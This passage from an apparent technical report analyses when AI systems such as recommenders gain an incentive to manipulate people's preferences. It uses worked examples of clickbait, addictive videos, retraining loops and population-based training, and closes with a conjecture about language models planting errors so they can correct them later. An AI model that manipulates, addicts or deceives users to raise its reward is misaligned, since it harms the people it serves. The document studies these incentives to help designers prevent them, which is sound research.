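When the horizon $H$ is one step, the agent can start the influencing policy but can't complete the change, so it loses reward without having any influence. The advantage of influence over inaction reaches 14 points at $H = 10$. The eleventh step earns 1 under both policies, and every later step earns less under influence than under inaction, so the advantage shrinks to zero at $H = 16$.

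A table in the same appendix gives the reward after the change as $10 - s$, where $s$ is the step number. Carroll and colleagues use $11 - s$ in their calculation, and only $11 - s$ produces their boundaries. With $10 - s$, the two policies would tie at horizons of 6 and 13, and influence would be strictly better only at horizons from 7 to 12.

The incentive disappears at 16 steps because the agent must either start at once or never start. If it could wait until ten steps remained to begin, it would keep its 14-point advantage at every longer horizon. With 100 steps, for example, it would earn 90 by waiting and 24 from the influencing plan, or 114 in total instead of 100. Similarly, if the agent could restore the person's old preferences without losing any reward once the reward had fallen to 1, it could keep the 14 extra points and go back to earning 1 per step. A designer who hopes that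 a longer horizon will remove an incentive should therefore check whether the agent could delay the influence or abandon it partway.

### An answer that never settles

In the alternating example from the appendix by Carroll and colleagues, the agent also has to choose at the first step. If it influences the person, it earns 1 at that step and 1 at every later step. If it does nothing, it earns a small amount $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, and the world then alternates between a state worth 2 and a state worth 0. (The paper lists the reward after influence under the old preference state, which must be a slip, since real-time reward would then count it as zero.)

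Influence earns $H$ in total. Inaction earns

$$\begin{cases} H - 1 + \epsilon & \text{if } H \text{ is odd,} \\ H + \epsilon & \text{if } H \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

Influence is therefore optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. If the episode has an odd number of steps, inaction ends with a step worth 0 and earns $1 - \epsilon$ less than influence overall. With one more step, inaction earns another 2, which brings its total to $\epsilon$ more than that of influence.

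Influence and inaction both have a long-run average of 1, since inaction's rewards of 2 and 0 average to 1. Theorem 1 requires a strictly higher average after the switch, so it doesn't apply. A very small difference between the averages would end the alternation. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, if each step after the first earns 1.01 under influence instead of 1, influence is optimal at every horizon from 51 onward. If each of those steps earns 0.99 instead, influence is never strictly better after $H = 49$.

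The choice in the alternating example always makes a difference of less than one point, but the example shows that the answer can keep changing no matter how long the horizon gets. Without a strict gap between the averages, a designer can't use a test at 1,000 steps to infer the answer at 1,001.

### When a system can influence people in more than one way

A recommender that can show clickbait can usually influence people in other ways too, and different kinds of influence are optimal at different horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that could mislead users into clicking or get them addicted. It can learn to use clickbait with a horizon of one step, but learning to create an addiction takes a longer one. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could therefore make addiction optimal, and shortening it to prevent addiction could bring clickbait back.

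We can put numbers on this by adding compulsive videos to the clickbait example. Only readers who still trust the recommendations will watch them. Such a reader scores each of the first five videos at 7, three points less than news. After five in a row, the reader is hooked and scores each further video at 13, more than any other option. The agent earns $35 + 13(H-5) = 13H - 30$ by getting the reader hooked, and $10H + 2$ by showing news with clickbait at the end.

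| Horizon | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Clickbait |
| 2–10 steps | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| 11 or more steps | Compulsive videos from the start |

A horizon of between two and ten steps gives the best result here, since the reader keeps both their trust and their old tastes until the last step. But such a range may not exist. If a single video could hook the reader, and the reader scored it at 10, the compulsive plan would earn 23 over two steps, compared with 22 for news followed by clickbait. The system would then open with clickbait at a horizon of one step and with a compulsive video at any longer horizon.

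To find a safe range, a designer would have to know the boundaries for every kind of influence the system could use, including kinds nobody has thought of. The horizon also affects how well the system does its ordinary work. For example, a two-step horizon prevents a tutoring system from getting anyone hooked, but also from teaching a long course.

### The person's own horizon

People can look ahead too. Someone who knows that a recommender learns from their responses may refuse content they would enjoy now so that they get better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a person must look for this to be worthwhile.

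In one of the paper's examples, a woman at work opens a music service because she wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. In the model, her rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. She listens longer when the service plays the singer, but calm music is worth more to her. The service maximizes her listening time, which is therefore a misleading measure of what she wants.

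Other listeners do prefer the singer, and the service doesn't know at first which type a listener is. Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as it can. The listeners commit first, each choosing how often to engage with each kind of music. The service knows these strategies from past data, updates its estimate of the listener's type after every response, and recommends whatever it expects to produce the most listening.

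If listeners like her are common enough, the service starts with calm music just because they would refuse the singer, so she needs no foresight. Otherwise it starts with the singer, and she can either listen every time or refuse once. Since only listeners who want calm music ever refuse, a single refusal gets her calm music from then on.

Let $r_a$ be her reward for engaging with the singer and $r_b$ her larger reward for calm music. She discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per interaction. Listening to the singer every time is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$ to her, and refusing is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$, since she gets nothing from the first interaction. Refusing is better when $\gamma > r_a/r_b$. Shirali expresses this as a condition on her effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$:

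$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

Refusing only some of the time is never better than both always refusing and never refusing, because the value of her strategy either rises steadily or falls steadily as she engages more often.

The threshold comes from applying the break-even formula to the person instead of the agent. She gives up $r_a$ for one step and gains $r_b - r_a$ at each later one, so $k = 1$, $c = r_a$ and $g = r_b - r_a$, and $k(1 + c/g)$ equals $r_b/(r_b - r_a)$. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, her effective horizon must be more than 5 interactions for the one-step sacrifice to be worthwhile. With a shorter horizon, she listens to the singer every time and loses 2 points per interaction for as long as the session lasts, whereas with a longer one her loss doesn't grow with the length of the session.

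Shirali stresses that the critical horizon can be long. For example, it rises to 20 interactions if the singer is worth 9.5. But it is longest when the two kinds of music are worth almost the same, and in this example she loses only half a point per interaction by giving in. When the singer is worth only 2 and she would lose 8 points each time, an effective horizon of 1.25 is enough.

The service's own discount factor doesn't appear in the threshold. It can affect whether the service starts with the singer, but once the service has started with the singer, making it more short-sighted wouldn't reduce the foresight she needs.

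A small change to the interface can reduce it. Suppose that she can click a button that gives her no benefit and costs her a small amount $\kappa$ in effort. Clicking tells the service what type of listener she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. She still has to engage with the singer rarely enough that calm music would produce more listening. If $\rho$ is the time she spends on a calm recommendation divided by the time she spends on one from the singer, she must engage with the singer just under a fraction $\rho$ of the time. The cost of steering the service falls from $r_a$ to about $(1-\rho)r_a + \kappa$, and the critical horizon becomes

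$$\frac{r_b - \rho r_a + \kappa}{r_b - r_a}.$$

This holds if $\kappa$ is less than $\rho r_a$. With rewards of 10 and 8, half as much time spent on calm music, and a click that reduces reward by 0.5, the critical horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.25. The click works as a signal because listeners who prefer the singer have no reason to click.

These results are theoretical and rest on the strong assumptions that users know exactly what each kind of content is worth to them and that the service knows every user's strategy. Shirali cites laboratory and online experiments by other researchers in which people changed their behaviour to shape later recommendations. These experiments support the idea that people steer algorithms, but not any particular value for the critical horizon.

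The listener's preferences also stay fixed, so when her horizon falls below the threshold, the service changes her behavior but not her preferences. If listening to the singer also made her like the singer more, she would find it harder to resist the longer she waited. Suppose the singer's value to her rose from 8 to 9 over several weeks. Her critical horizon would double from 5 interactions to 10. With an effective horizon of 7, she would have refused at the start, but after those weeks she would no longer think refusing was worthwhile. If the singer's value rose above 10, she would no longer have any reason to refuse.

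## How discounting changes the answer

The music listener in Shirali's example has no fixed horizon. She counts every later interaction, but gives it less weight the further off it is. Designers often train agents to do the same, and Grand-Clément and Petrik call this the most popular way to define optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning. The agent multiplies a reward that is $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and maximizes

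$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted total stays finite even though the run never ends.

### The break-even discount factor

Take a shift that is certain to succeed and lasts. Compared with the best plan that leaves the person's preferences alone, the agent loses $c$ at each of the first $k$ steps and gains $g$ at every later one. The discounted difference is

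$$-c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) + g\,(\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^k (c+g) - c}{1-\gamma},$$

so the shift pays when

$$\gamma^k > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For Bob, $c/(c+g)$ is $110/200 = 0.55$. If one showing converts him, influence is optimal when $\gamma$ is above 0.55. If he needs five showings, $\gamma$ must be above the fifth root of 0.55, which is about 0.89. The listener's condition for refusing the singer, $\gamma > r_a/r_b$, is the same formula with $k = 1$.

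Waiting $d$ steps multiplies the advantage of the shift by $\gamma^d$, so an agent that gains from the shift does best to start at once. When Bob's scores change gradually, the order of the losses matters too, whereas with a fixed horizon only their total matters. If he scores the five showings at −100, −60, −20, 20 and 60, the threshold is about 0.81.

Suppose now that each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability $p$, and that the new preferences wear off with probability $q$ per step. Let $A$ be the discounted advantage of making an attempt whenever the person is in the old state, starting from that state, and let $D$ be the same advantage starting from the new state. Then

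$$A = -c + \gamma\,[\,pD + (1-p)A\,], \qquad D = g + \gamma\,[\,(1-q)D + qA\,].$$

Solving the second equation for $D$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$A = \frac{\gamma p g - c\,(1 - \gamma + \gamma q)}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma(p+q))}.$$

The denominator is positive, so attempts pay when the numerator is positive, that is, when

$$\gamma\,(c + pg - qc) > c.$$

If $pg$ exceeds $qc$, $\gamma$ must be above $c/(c + pg - qc)$. Otherwise no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With Bob's numbers, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the threshold is $110/144$, or about 0.76.

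### Discount factors close to 1

By Theorem 1, a higher average reward after the switch creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. A similar result holds for discount factors close to 1. It rests on David Blackwell's 1962 proof that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, also has the best long-run average reward.

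Knowing that a policy is Blackwell optimal isn't enough to predict what an agent with a high discount factor will do, because another policy may be just as good at some of those discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate this with a choice between three plans:

- Plan A earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards.
- Plan B earns 0, then 6, then −8, which is worth $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$.
- Plan C earns 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, which is worth $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$.

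Plan A is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upward, but plan C ties with it at exactly 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, is the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Because of the tie, it is 3/4 here rather than 1/2.

The proof that $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ exists and is below 1 in every finite MDP starts from the value of a fixed rule, which solves a set of linear equations and is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between the values of two rules is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. A finite model has finitely many fixed rules and starting states, so the ranking of the rules changes at only finitely many discount factors below 1 and stays the same between the last of these and 1.

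This applies to a DR-MDP once it has been reduced to an ordinary MDP. Suppose the model is finite and the person would keep their initial preferences if left alone. Suppose also the best long-run average reward is strictly higher than the best average available without changing those preferences. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every discount factor above $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$.

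To see why, suppose the agent may use only actions that are certain to leave the person's preferences unchanged. This restricted problem is an ordinary MDP, so with discounting some fixed rule does at least as well in it as any time-dependent plan. If that rule were optimal in the full problem at some $\gamma$ above $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, we could complete it with optimal actions in the states it never reaches. The completed rule would be Blackwell optimal and would have the best long-run average, which contradicts the assumption.

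This version covers more models than Theorem 1. It allows random transitions, relapses and any finite number of preference states, as long as the averages include the results of failed attempts. It also avoids the difficulty with time-dependent plans.

For Mina, the retired woman who would come to love sailing, the plan that includes the course earns

$$9 - 10\gamma + \frac{8\gamma^2}{1-\gamma},$$

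while keeping her in town earns $6/(1-\gamma)$. The sailing plan is better than staying in town, and than every other plan without the course, when $\gamma$ is above $(19 + \sqrt{145})/36$, or about 0.862. This is also the Blackwell discount factor of her model.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound on $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ for a model with $n$ states. It assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $m$, and that no numerator of a reward is larger than $r_\infty$ in size. Then

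$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2n-1, \quad L = 2n\, r_\infty\, m^{2n}\, 4^n.$$

The proof uses a result from number theory about how close together two roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be.

Later work has brought the bound down a long way. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, needed to separate a root only from 1, not from every other root, which allowed a stronger result. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved it again by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They use the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and show that

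$$\rho_{\text{bw}} \ge \frac{1}{4\,W M^{n-1} \binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}},$$

where $W$ is the largest size of a reward, with all rewards scaled to whole numbers, and $M$ is the common denominator of the transition probabilities.

Bob's model has two states and no randomness. Dividing his scores by ten gives $W = 10$ and $M = 1$ and doesn't change which policies are optimal. The bounds compare with the true value as follows.

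| Source of the value | Blackwell discount factor for Bob |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | below $1 - 4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | at most 0.9993 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | at most 0.992 |
| Direct calculation | 0.55 |

A bound of this type guarantees an incentive only above a certain discount factor. In Bob's case the incentive begins far below that point, so a designer can't treat lower discount factors as safe.

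In some models, however, the threshold is extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that has the form of an influence problem. An agent can give up some reward to begin a sequence of $n-1$ stages, each of which succeeds with probability $1/M$. Any failure sends it back to the start, and completing the sequence permanently raises its reward by 1 per step. If there are five stages, each with a one in ten chance of success, and the agent gives up 1 unit of reward each time it starts, the attempt is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.99999. Each additional stage brings the threshold about ten times closer to 1.

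Full Blackwell optimality is more than an influence incentive requires. It is enough that every discounted-optimal policy has the best long-run average reward, which can happen at a lower discount factor. For deterministic models with at least five states, the bound that Allamigeon and colleagues prove for this weaker property is

$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{4W\binom{n+1}{3}}.$$

The denominator grows with the cube of the number of states instead of exponentially. But with 100 states and rewards of up to 10, the result still guarantees an incentive only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is above about 6.7 million.

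A designer who knows more about the model can do better. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound that depends on the smallest difference between the long-run averages of two policies, as Gaubert and colleagues point out. The smaller the difference, the closer to 1 the discount factor may have to be. If Mina scored weeks at the coast after the course at 6.01 instead of 8, the averages would differ by only 0.01, and the threshold would rise from 0.862 to about 0.9992.

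### Discounting compared with a fixed horizon

A common rule of thumb treats a discount factor $\gamma$ as a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. We can work out when this is right by imagining that the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The reward at step $t$ then counts only if the episode has survived $t$ chances to end, which has probability $\gamma^t$. For any fixed plan, let $r_t$ be its reward at step $t$ and $U_H$ its total over the first $H$ steps. Then

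$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = \sum_{H=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}\, U_H.$$

The discounted total is therefore an average over every possible horizon, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is only their mean length. Many of these horizons are much shorter than the mean, and a few are much longer.

The rule of thumb is exact if an attempt takes one step and its effect never wears off. Influence is then worthwhile when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is above $1 + c/(pg)$, the same threshold as for a fixed horizon $H$. For slower shifts, the rule overstates the discount factor needed. If Bob converts after five showings, a fixed horizon has to be longer than 11.1 steps, but a discounting agent gains from converting him once $1/(1-\gamma)$ is above 8.9, because the long episodes in the average bring large gains.

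The difference is even greater when the gain is large. Suppose a shift takes five steps, with $c = 1$ and $g = 99$. An agent with a fixed horizon of five steps or fewer can't profit from it, because the episode ends before any gain arrives. A discounting agent profits when $\gamma$ is above 0.40, even though $1/(1-\gamma)$ is only about 1.7 at that threshold. Discounting makes slow influence less valuable but doesn't rule it out entirely, as a short fixed horizon can.

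Relapses can produce errors in the other direction. The table uses Bob's numbers with half of all attempts succeeding.

| Chance of reverting per step ($q$) | Fixed horizon at which influence pays | Discount factor above which it pays | $1/(1-\gamma)$ at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | from 4 steps | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | from 4 steps | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | from 5 steps | 0.90 | 10.2 |
| 0.4 | from 9 steps | 0.991 | 111 |
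| 0.5 | never | never | – |

At $q = 0.4$, an attempt loses the agent 110 in reward and eventually gains it $0.5 \times 90/0.4 = 112.5$ on average. The net gain is only about 2% of the loss, and the gains arrive an average of 2.5 steps after the loss, so discounting them by 1% per step turns the attempt into a net loss. An agent with a nine-step horizon counts the gains in full, so it makes the attempt, while one with $\gamma = 0.99$ leaves Bob alone.

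#### No last step

With a fixed horizon, the recommender in the clickbait example saved its clickbait for the last step. A discounting agent has no last step to wait for. If it shows a trusting reader clickbait, it gains 2 points now and loses 4 at every later step, so the discounted advantage is

$$2 - \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is positive only when $\gamma$ is below 1/3. Above that value, the optimal policy shows news at every step, and the incentive disappears instead of moving to the end.

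The same recommender could also hook readers with compulsive videos, which earn 3 points less than news for five steps and 3 points more afterwards. This gives a higher discounted reward than news when $\gamma^5$ is above 1/2, which means $\gamma$ is above about 0.87. When $\gamma$ is between 1/3 and about 0.87, the recommender has no incentive to use either clickbait or compulsive videos. No fixed horizon removes both incentives, and discounting can't always do so either. If a single video hooked the reader and earned as much as news, the recommender would use clickbait when $\gamma$ was below 2/9 and compulsive videos when it was above.

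#### The alternating example

Averaging over horizons also smooths out the example in which influence is optimal at odd horizons and inaction at even ones. Influence earns 1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Inaction earns $\epsilon$ and then alternates between 2 and 0, so it is worth $\epsilon + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The difference is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} - \epsilon = \frac{1}{1+\gamma} - \epsilon.$$

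The first term on the right, $1/(1+\gamma)$, is the probability that an episode that ends at random has an odd number of steps. It falls steadily from 1 towards 1/2 as $\gamma$ rises, so the answer can change at most once. If $\epsilon$ is 1/2 or less, influence is optimal at every discount factor. If $\epsilon$ is 0.8, influence is optimal below $\gamma = 0.25$ and inaction above it.

Because the long-run averages are tied, one-off differences in reward decide the result even when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) discusses a similar tie in a two-state model, where all policies average −1 per step and the better one has the higher discounted total only when $\gamma$ is above 10/11. But if $\gamma$ is too close to 1, a computer with limited precision may not be able to tell the policies apart, because the shared average makes up almost all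 of each total.

#### Influence that pays at some horizons but at no discount factor

In the example where influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15, it earns −10 at each of the first two steps and $11 - t$ at each later step $t$, while inaction always earns 1. The discounted advantage of influence is

$$-11 - 11\gamma + \sum_{t=2}^{\infty}(10-t)\gamma^t = \frac{10}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} - 21 - 20\gamma.$$

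At $\gamma = 0$ this is −11. It first falls, then rises to a maximum of about −7 near $\gamma = 0.80$, and then falls without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Influence is therefore not optimal at any discount factor. No value of $\gamma$ makes the episode's random end fall mostly between 6 and 15 steps. If $\gamma$ is low, most episodes end before the agent has recovered its early losses, and if $\gamma$ is high, too many continue until the rewards from influence have become very poor.

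The rewards in this example fall forever, so on an unlimited run the model has infinitely many states and Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover it. A finite version, in which the reward from influence stops falling once it reaches 0, gives the same answer. Influence is then strictly better at every horizon from 6 to 24, but its discounted advantage never rises above about −0.6.

Influence can also be optimal at every discount factor without being optimal at every finite horizon. In an earlier example, leaving the person alone earned 1 per step, and influence earned 3, then −3, then 4 at every later step. Influence isn't optimal at a horizon of two steps, but its discounted advantage is $(7\gamma^2 - 6\gamma + 2)/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive at every discount factor.

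#### How often the answer can change

In a finite model, the difference in value between two fixed policies changes sign only finitely many times as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1. The possible discount factors therefore divide into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). Lengthening the horizon, by contrast, can keep changing the answer indefinitely.

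The optimal policy changes only finitely often as the discount factor varies, but it can change many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is a deterministic model with two policies in which the better policy changes at each one. They find the rewards by fitting a polynomial that crosses a constant at the chosen points. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also notes that one policy can be optimal on several separate intervals of discount factors.

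If the only options are plan A, which leaves the person alone, and plan B, which influences them, influence is optimal only when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A designer who tested 0.1 and 0.9 would find no incentive to influence the person and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

### What moves the threshold

For the simple shifts at the start of this section, each quantity moves the threshold in only one direction. The table doubles one quantity at a time, using Bob's values of $c = 110$ and $g = 90$. The row for $k$ assumes that the shift is certain and lasting, and the other rows start from $k = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$.

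| Quantity doubled | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step, $c$ | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gain per step, $g$ | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Steps the shift takes, $k$ | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chance of success, $p$ | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Chance of reverting, $q$ | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Doubling $g$ has the same effect as doubling $p$ because the formula depends only on their product. Raising $k$ moves the threshold closer to 1, but it always stays below 1. Raising $q$ to $pg/c$, about 0.41 here, removes the incentive at every discount factor.

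## Finding the horizon that training really uses

The break-even conditions describe optimal policies for a known horizon or discount factor. To apply them to a real system, we have to know how far ahead its training rewards it for looking, which may differ from the value in its settings. We also have to know whether the system learns to influence people at all. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive to influence people because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it settles on a policy that is only locally optimal.

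### Episode length and planning depth

A horizon of $H$ steps can be an episode length or a planning depth. If it is an episode length, the task ends after $H$ steps and the agent maximizes the total reward up to that point. If it is a planning depth, the task continues, and at every step the agent finds the best plan for the next $H$ steps and takes only its first action. In the backward recursion, this agent always acts as if $H$ steps were left, whereas an agent with a fixed episode length uses the number of steps that remain.

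Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can stay where it is, which earns 1 per step, or go, which earns more than 1 once and nothing afterwards. Suppose going earns 2. In a ten-step episode, the agent stays for nine steps and goes at the last one, for a total of 11. With a planning depth of ten, it starts with the same plan. But after each step it makes a new ten-step plan, which again leaves going until the end, so it never goes and earns 1 per step forever. With a planning depth of one, it goes immediately and its long-run average is 0.

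The clickbait example has the same structure. The recommender shows clickbait only at the last step of an episode, so making episodes longer just postpones the incentive to show it. If the recommender instead plans at least two steps ahead at every step, including the last, the incentive disappears and it never shows a trusting reader clickbait. Hiding the number of steps left from the recommender can also remove the incentive. A fixed rule that can't depend on that number has to treat a trusting reader the same way throughout, and in episodes of two or more steps it earns most by showing only news.

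An agent that keeps replanning can even postpone influence forever while always intending to carry it out. This can happen in the example where influence benefits the agent only at horizons from 6 to 15, if the agent can choose when to start. The advantage of influence is greatest when ten or eleven steps remain. With a planning depth of 6 to 10, the agent starts immediately. With a depth of 12 or more, its best plan is to wait before starting, and it makes this plan again at every step.

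The system gains most by converting Bob as early as possible, so replanning doesn't protect him. With a planning depth of three or more, it shows him the content at the first step and keeps him converted each time it replans.

### How retraining lengthens the horizon

Many recommenders predict some measure of success for each candidate item and show the item with the highest prediction, without planning ahead. Their horizon may still be much longer than one step, because the measure itself may cover a long period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, whose recommender in 2016 chose videos by the watch time it predicted for the whole session.

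They argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own data, the system can approach the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. The process is a loop:

1. Train a predictor $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the long-term measure when a user in situation $s$ sees item $a$.
2. Deploy the rule that always shows the item with the highest prediction.
3. Record how users respond.
4. Continue training the predictor on these records, and return to step 2.

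The records show how well sessions go under the current rule, so the updated predictor estimates the value of taking an action now and following that rule afterwards. If the estimates are accurate, choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a rule that is at least as good. This is policy iteration with a learned predictor in place of an exact calculation. Carroll and colleagues say they had not seen this argument published, though some people who build recommenders already knew of it.

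Bob's case shows how the loop can lead the system to start influencing him. Suppose the measure is his total score over the rest of a ten-step session, and the initial rule is to leave him alone. Suppose the system also makes occasional random choices, enough that the records contain both actions in both states, but too few to affect the totals noticeably.

| Action with ten steps left | Prediction after the first round | Prediction after the second round |
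|---|---|---|
| Leaving natural Bob alone | 100 | 100 |
| Showing natural Bob the content | −120 | 800 |
| Leaving influenced Bob alone | −10 | −10 |
| Showing influenced Bob the content | 80 | 1,000 |

In the first round, converting Bob looks bad because the current rule would then leave influenced Bob alone, which he scores at −100 in total. But the predictor also learns that influenced Bob should see the content, because he scores a step with it at 80 and a step without it at −10. The second rule therefore leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing the content to anyone converted by a random choice. In those people's records, conversion now leads to a total of 800. The third rule converts natural Bob whenever three or more steps remain, which is the optimal policy, even though each rule only picks the action with the highest prediction.

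If the predictions are accurate and account for the number of steps left, the rule becomes optimal for a session of $H$ steps after at most $H$ updates. With one step left, the prediction is just the immediate score, so the first update makes the rule optimal there. With two steps left, the predictions are then based on an optimal last step, so the second update makes the rule optimal there too. In general, after $k$ updates the rule is optimal whenever $k$ or fewer steps remain. Bob's case needs only two updates.

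The break-even formula should therefore use the longest horizon covered by the measures that the system predicts. That horizon is one session if the system predicts watch time per session, and may be months if it predicts retention. If the system predicts only the next click, accurate retraining doesn't lengthen its horizon, because the value of a click now doesn't depend on the rule the system follows afterwards.

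Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, that users and content change while the system is learning, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices, for example to add variety. How much these factors weaken the system's influence on users was still an open question when they wrote. In addition, a predictor trained on both old and new records estimates the results of a mixture of past rules.

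The loop also requires that the records contain the influence. If Bob converts only after five showings in a row, and the system shows the content at random one time in a hundred, a run of five happens about once in ten billion tries. A platform with a billion ten-step sessions a day would record such a run less than once a day. Influence that takes one step is much easier to find, even if slower influence would earn more reward.

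### Selection among short-sighted learners

A company may also run several versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best, which adds an outer loop of selection around the ordinary training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that such a loop can make learners behave as if they cared about the future, even when each learner's discount factor is 0. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if the learner would.

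The test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice at the previous step.

| | Defecting now | Cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| After defecting | −½ | −1 |
| After cooperating | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor above ½. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. In this test, the designer wants the agent to defect, because cooperating represents giving up reward now to change the environment for later.

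The learners used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a discount factor of 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, every $T$ steps, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. The learners almost always defected without population-based training but often cooperated with it, especially when the population was large and $T$ was small, even though their rewards and discount factors had not changed.

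The learners may have cooperated because the outer loop takes account of a longer period than they do. A learner that cooperates early in the interval is in a better position at the last step, which is the step the outer loop scores. But this doesn't explain why the learners also cooperated when the interval was a single step.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, until one starts to defect. It earns ½, so the outer loop copies it. At the next step it defects again, but its earlier defection reduces its reward to −½, the lowest in the group. Persistent defectors therefore keep falling behind persistent cooperators.

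They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. When its estimate for defecting rose, it defected several times in a row, and the resulting rewards of −½ brought the estimate back down. This result depended on a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without them, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs show that an agent can fail to be short-sighted even with a discount factor of 0, but not how often this happens in practice.

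Moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step largely restored defection, because the benefit of each learner's cooperation then went to a different learner. The exception was a population of ten with a one-step interval, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They trained twenty learners to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate learners every ten steps. Showing an article to one type of user always made that type more interested in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the articles they saw interested them. Selection made the predictions more accurate. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Above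 60% accuracy, learners under selection caused more change than equally accurate learners without it, but below 60% they caused less.

This experiment varied the effective horizon only by adding or removing the outer loop, and the rules of the simulation guaranteed that interests could change. The simulated interests did change, but part of the gain in accuracy could have come from losing hard-to-predict users. The main results also held only when the mix of users changed faster than each user's interests. Moving learners between environments had worked in the simpler test but did not help here.

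Language models may face similar selection. *ai mistake seeding*, an argument on the forum LessWrong, concerns models that earn reward for correcting errors. Training that rewards only the last response doesn't directly reinforce errors in earlier turns. But an outer loop that selects among trained models could favor one that plants errors to correct later. This is a conjecture, but Krueger and colleagues' results make the mechanism plausible.

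### Recommenders that learn to shift preferences

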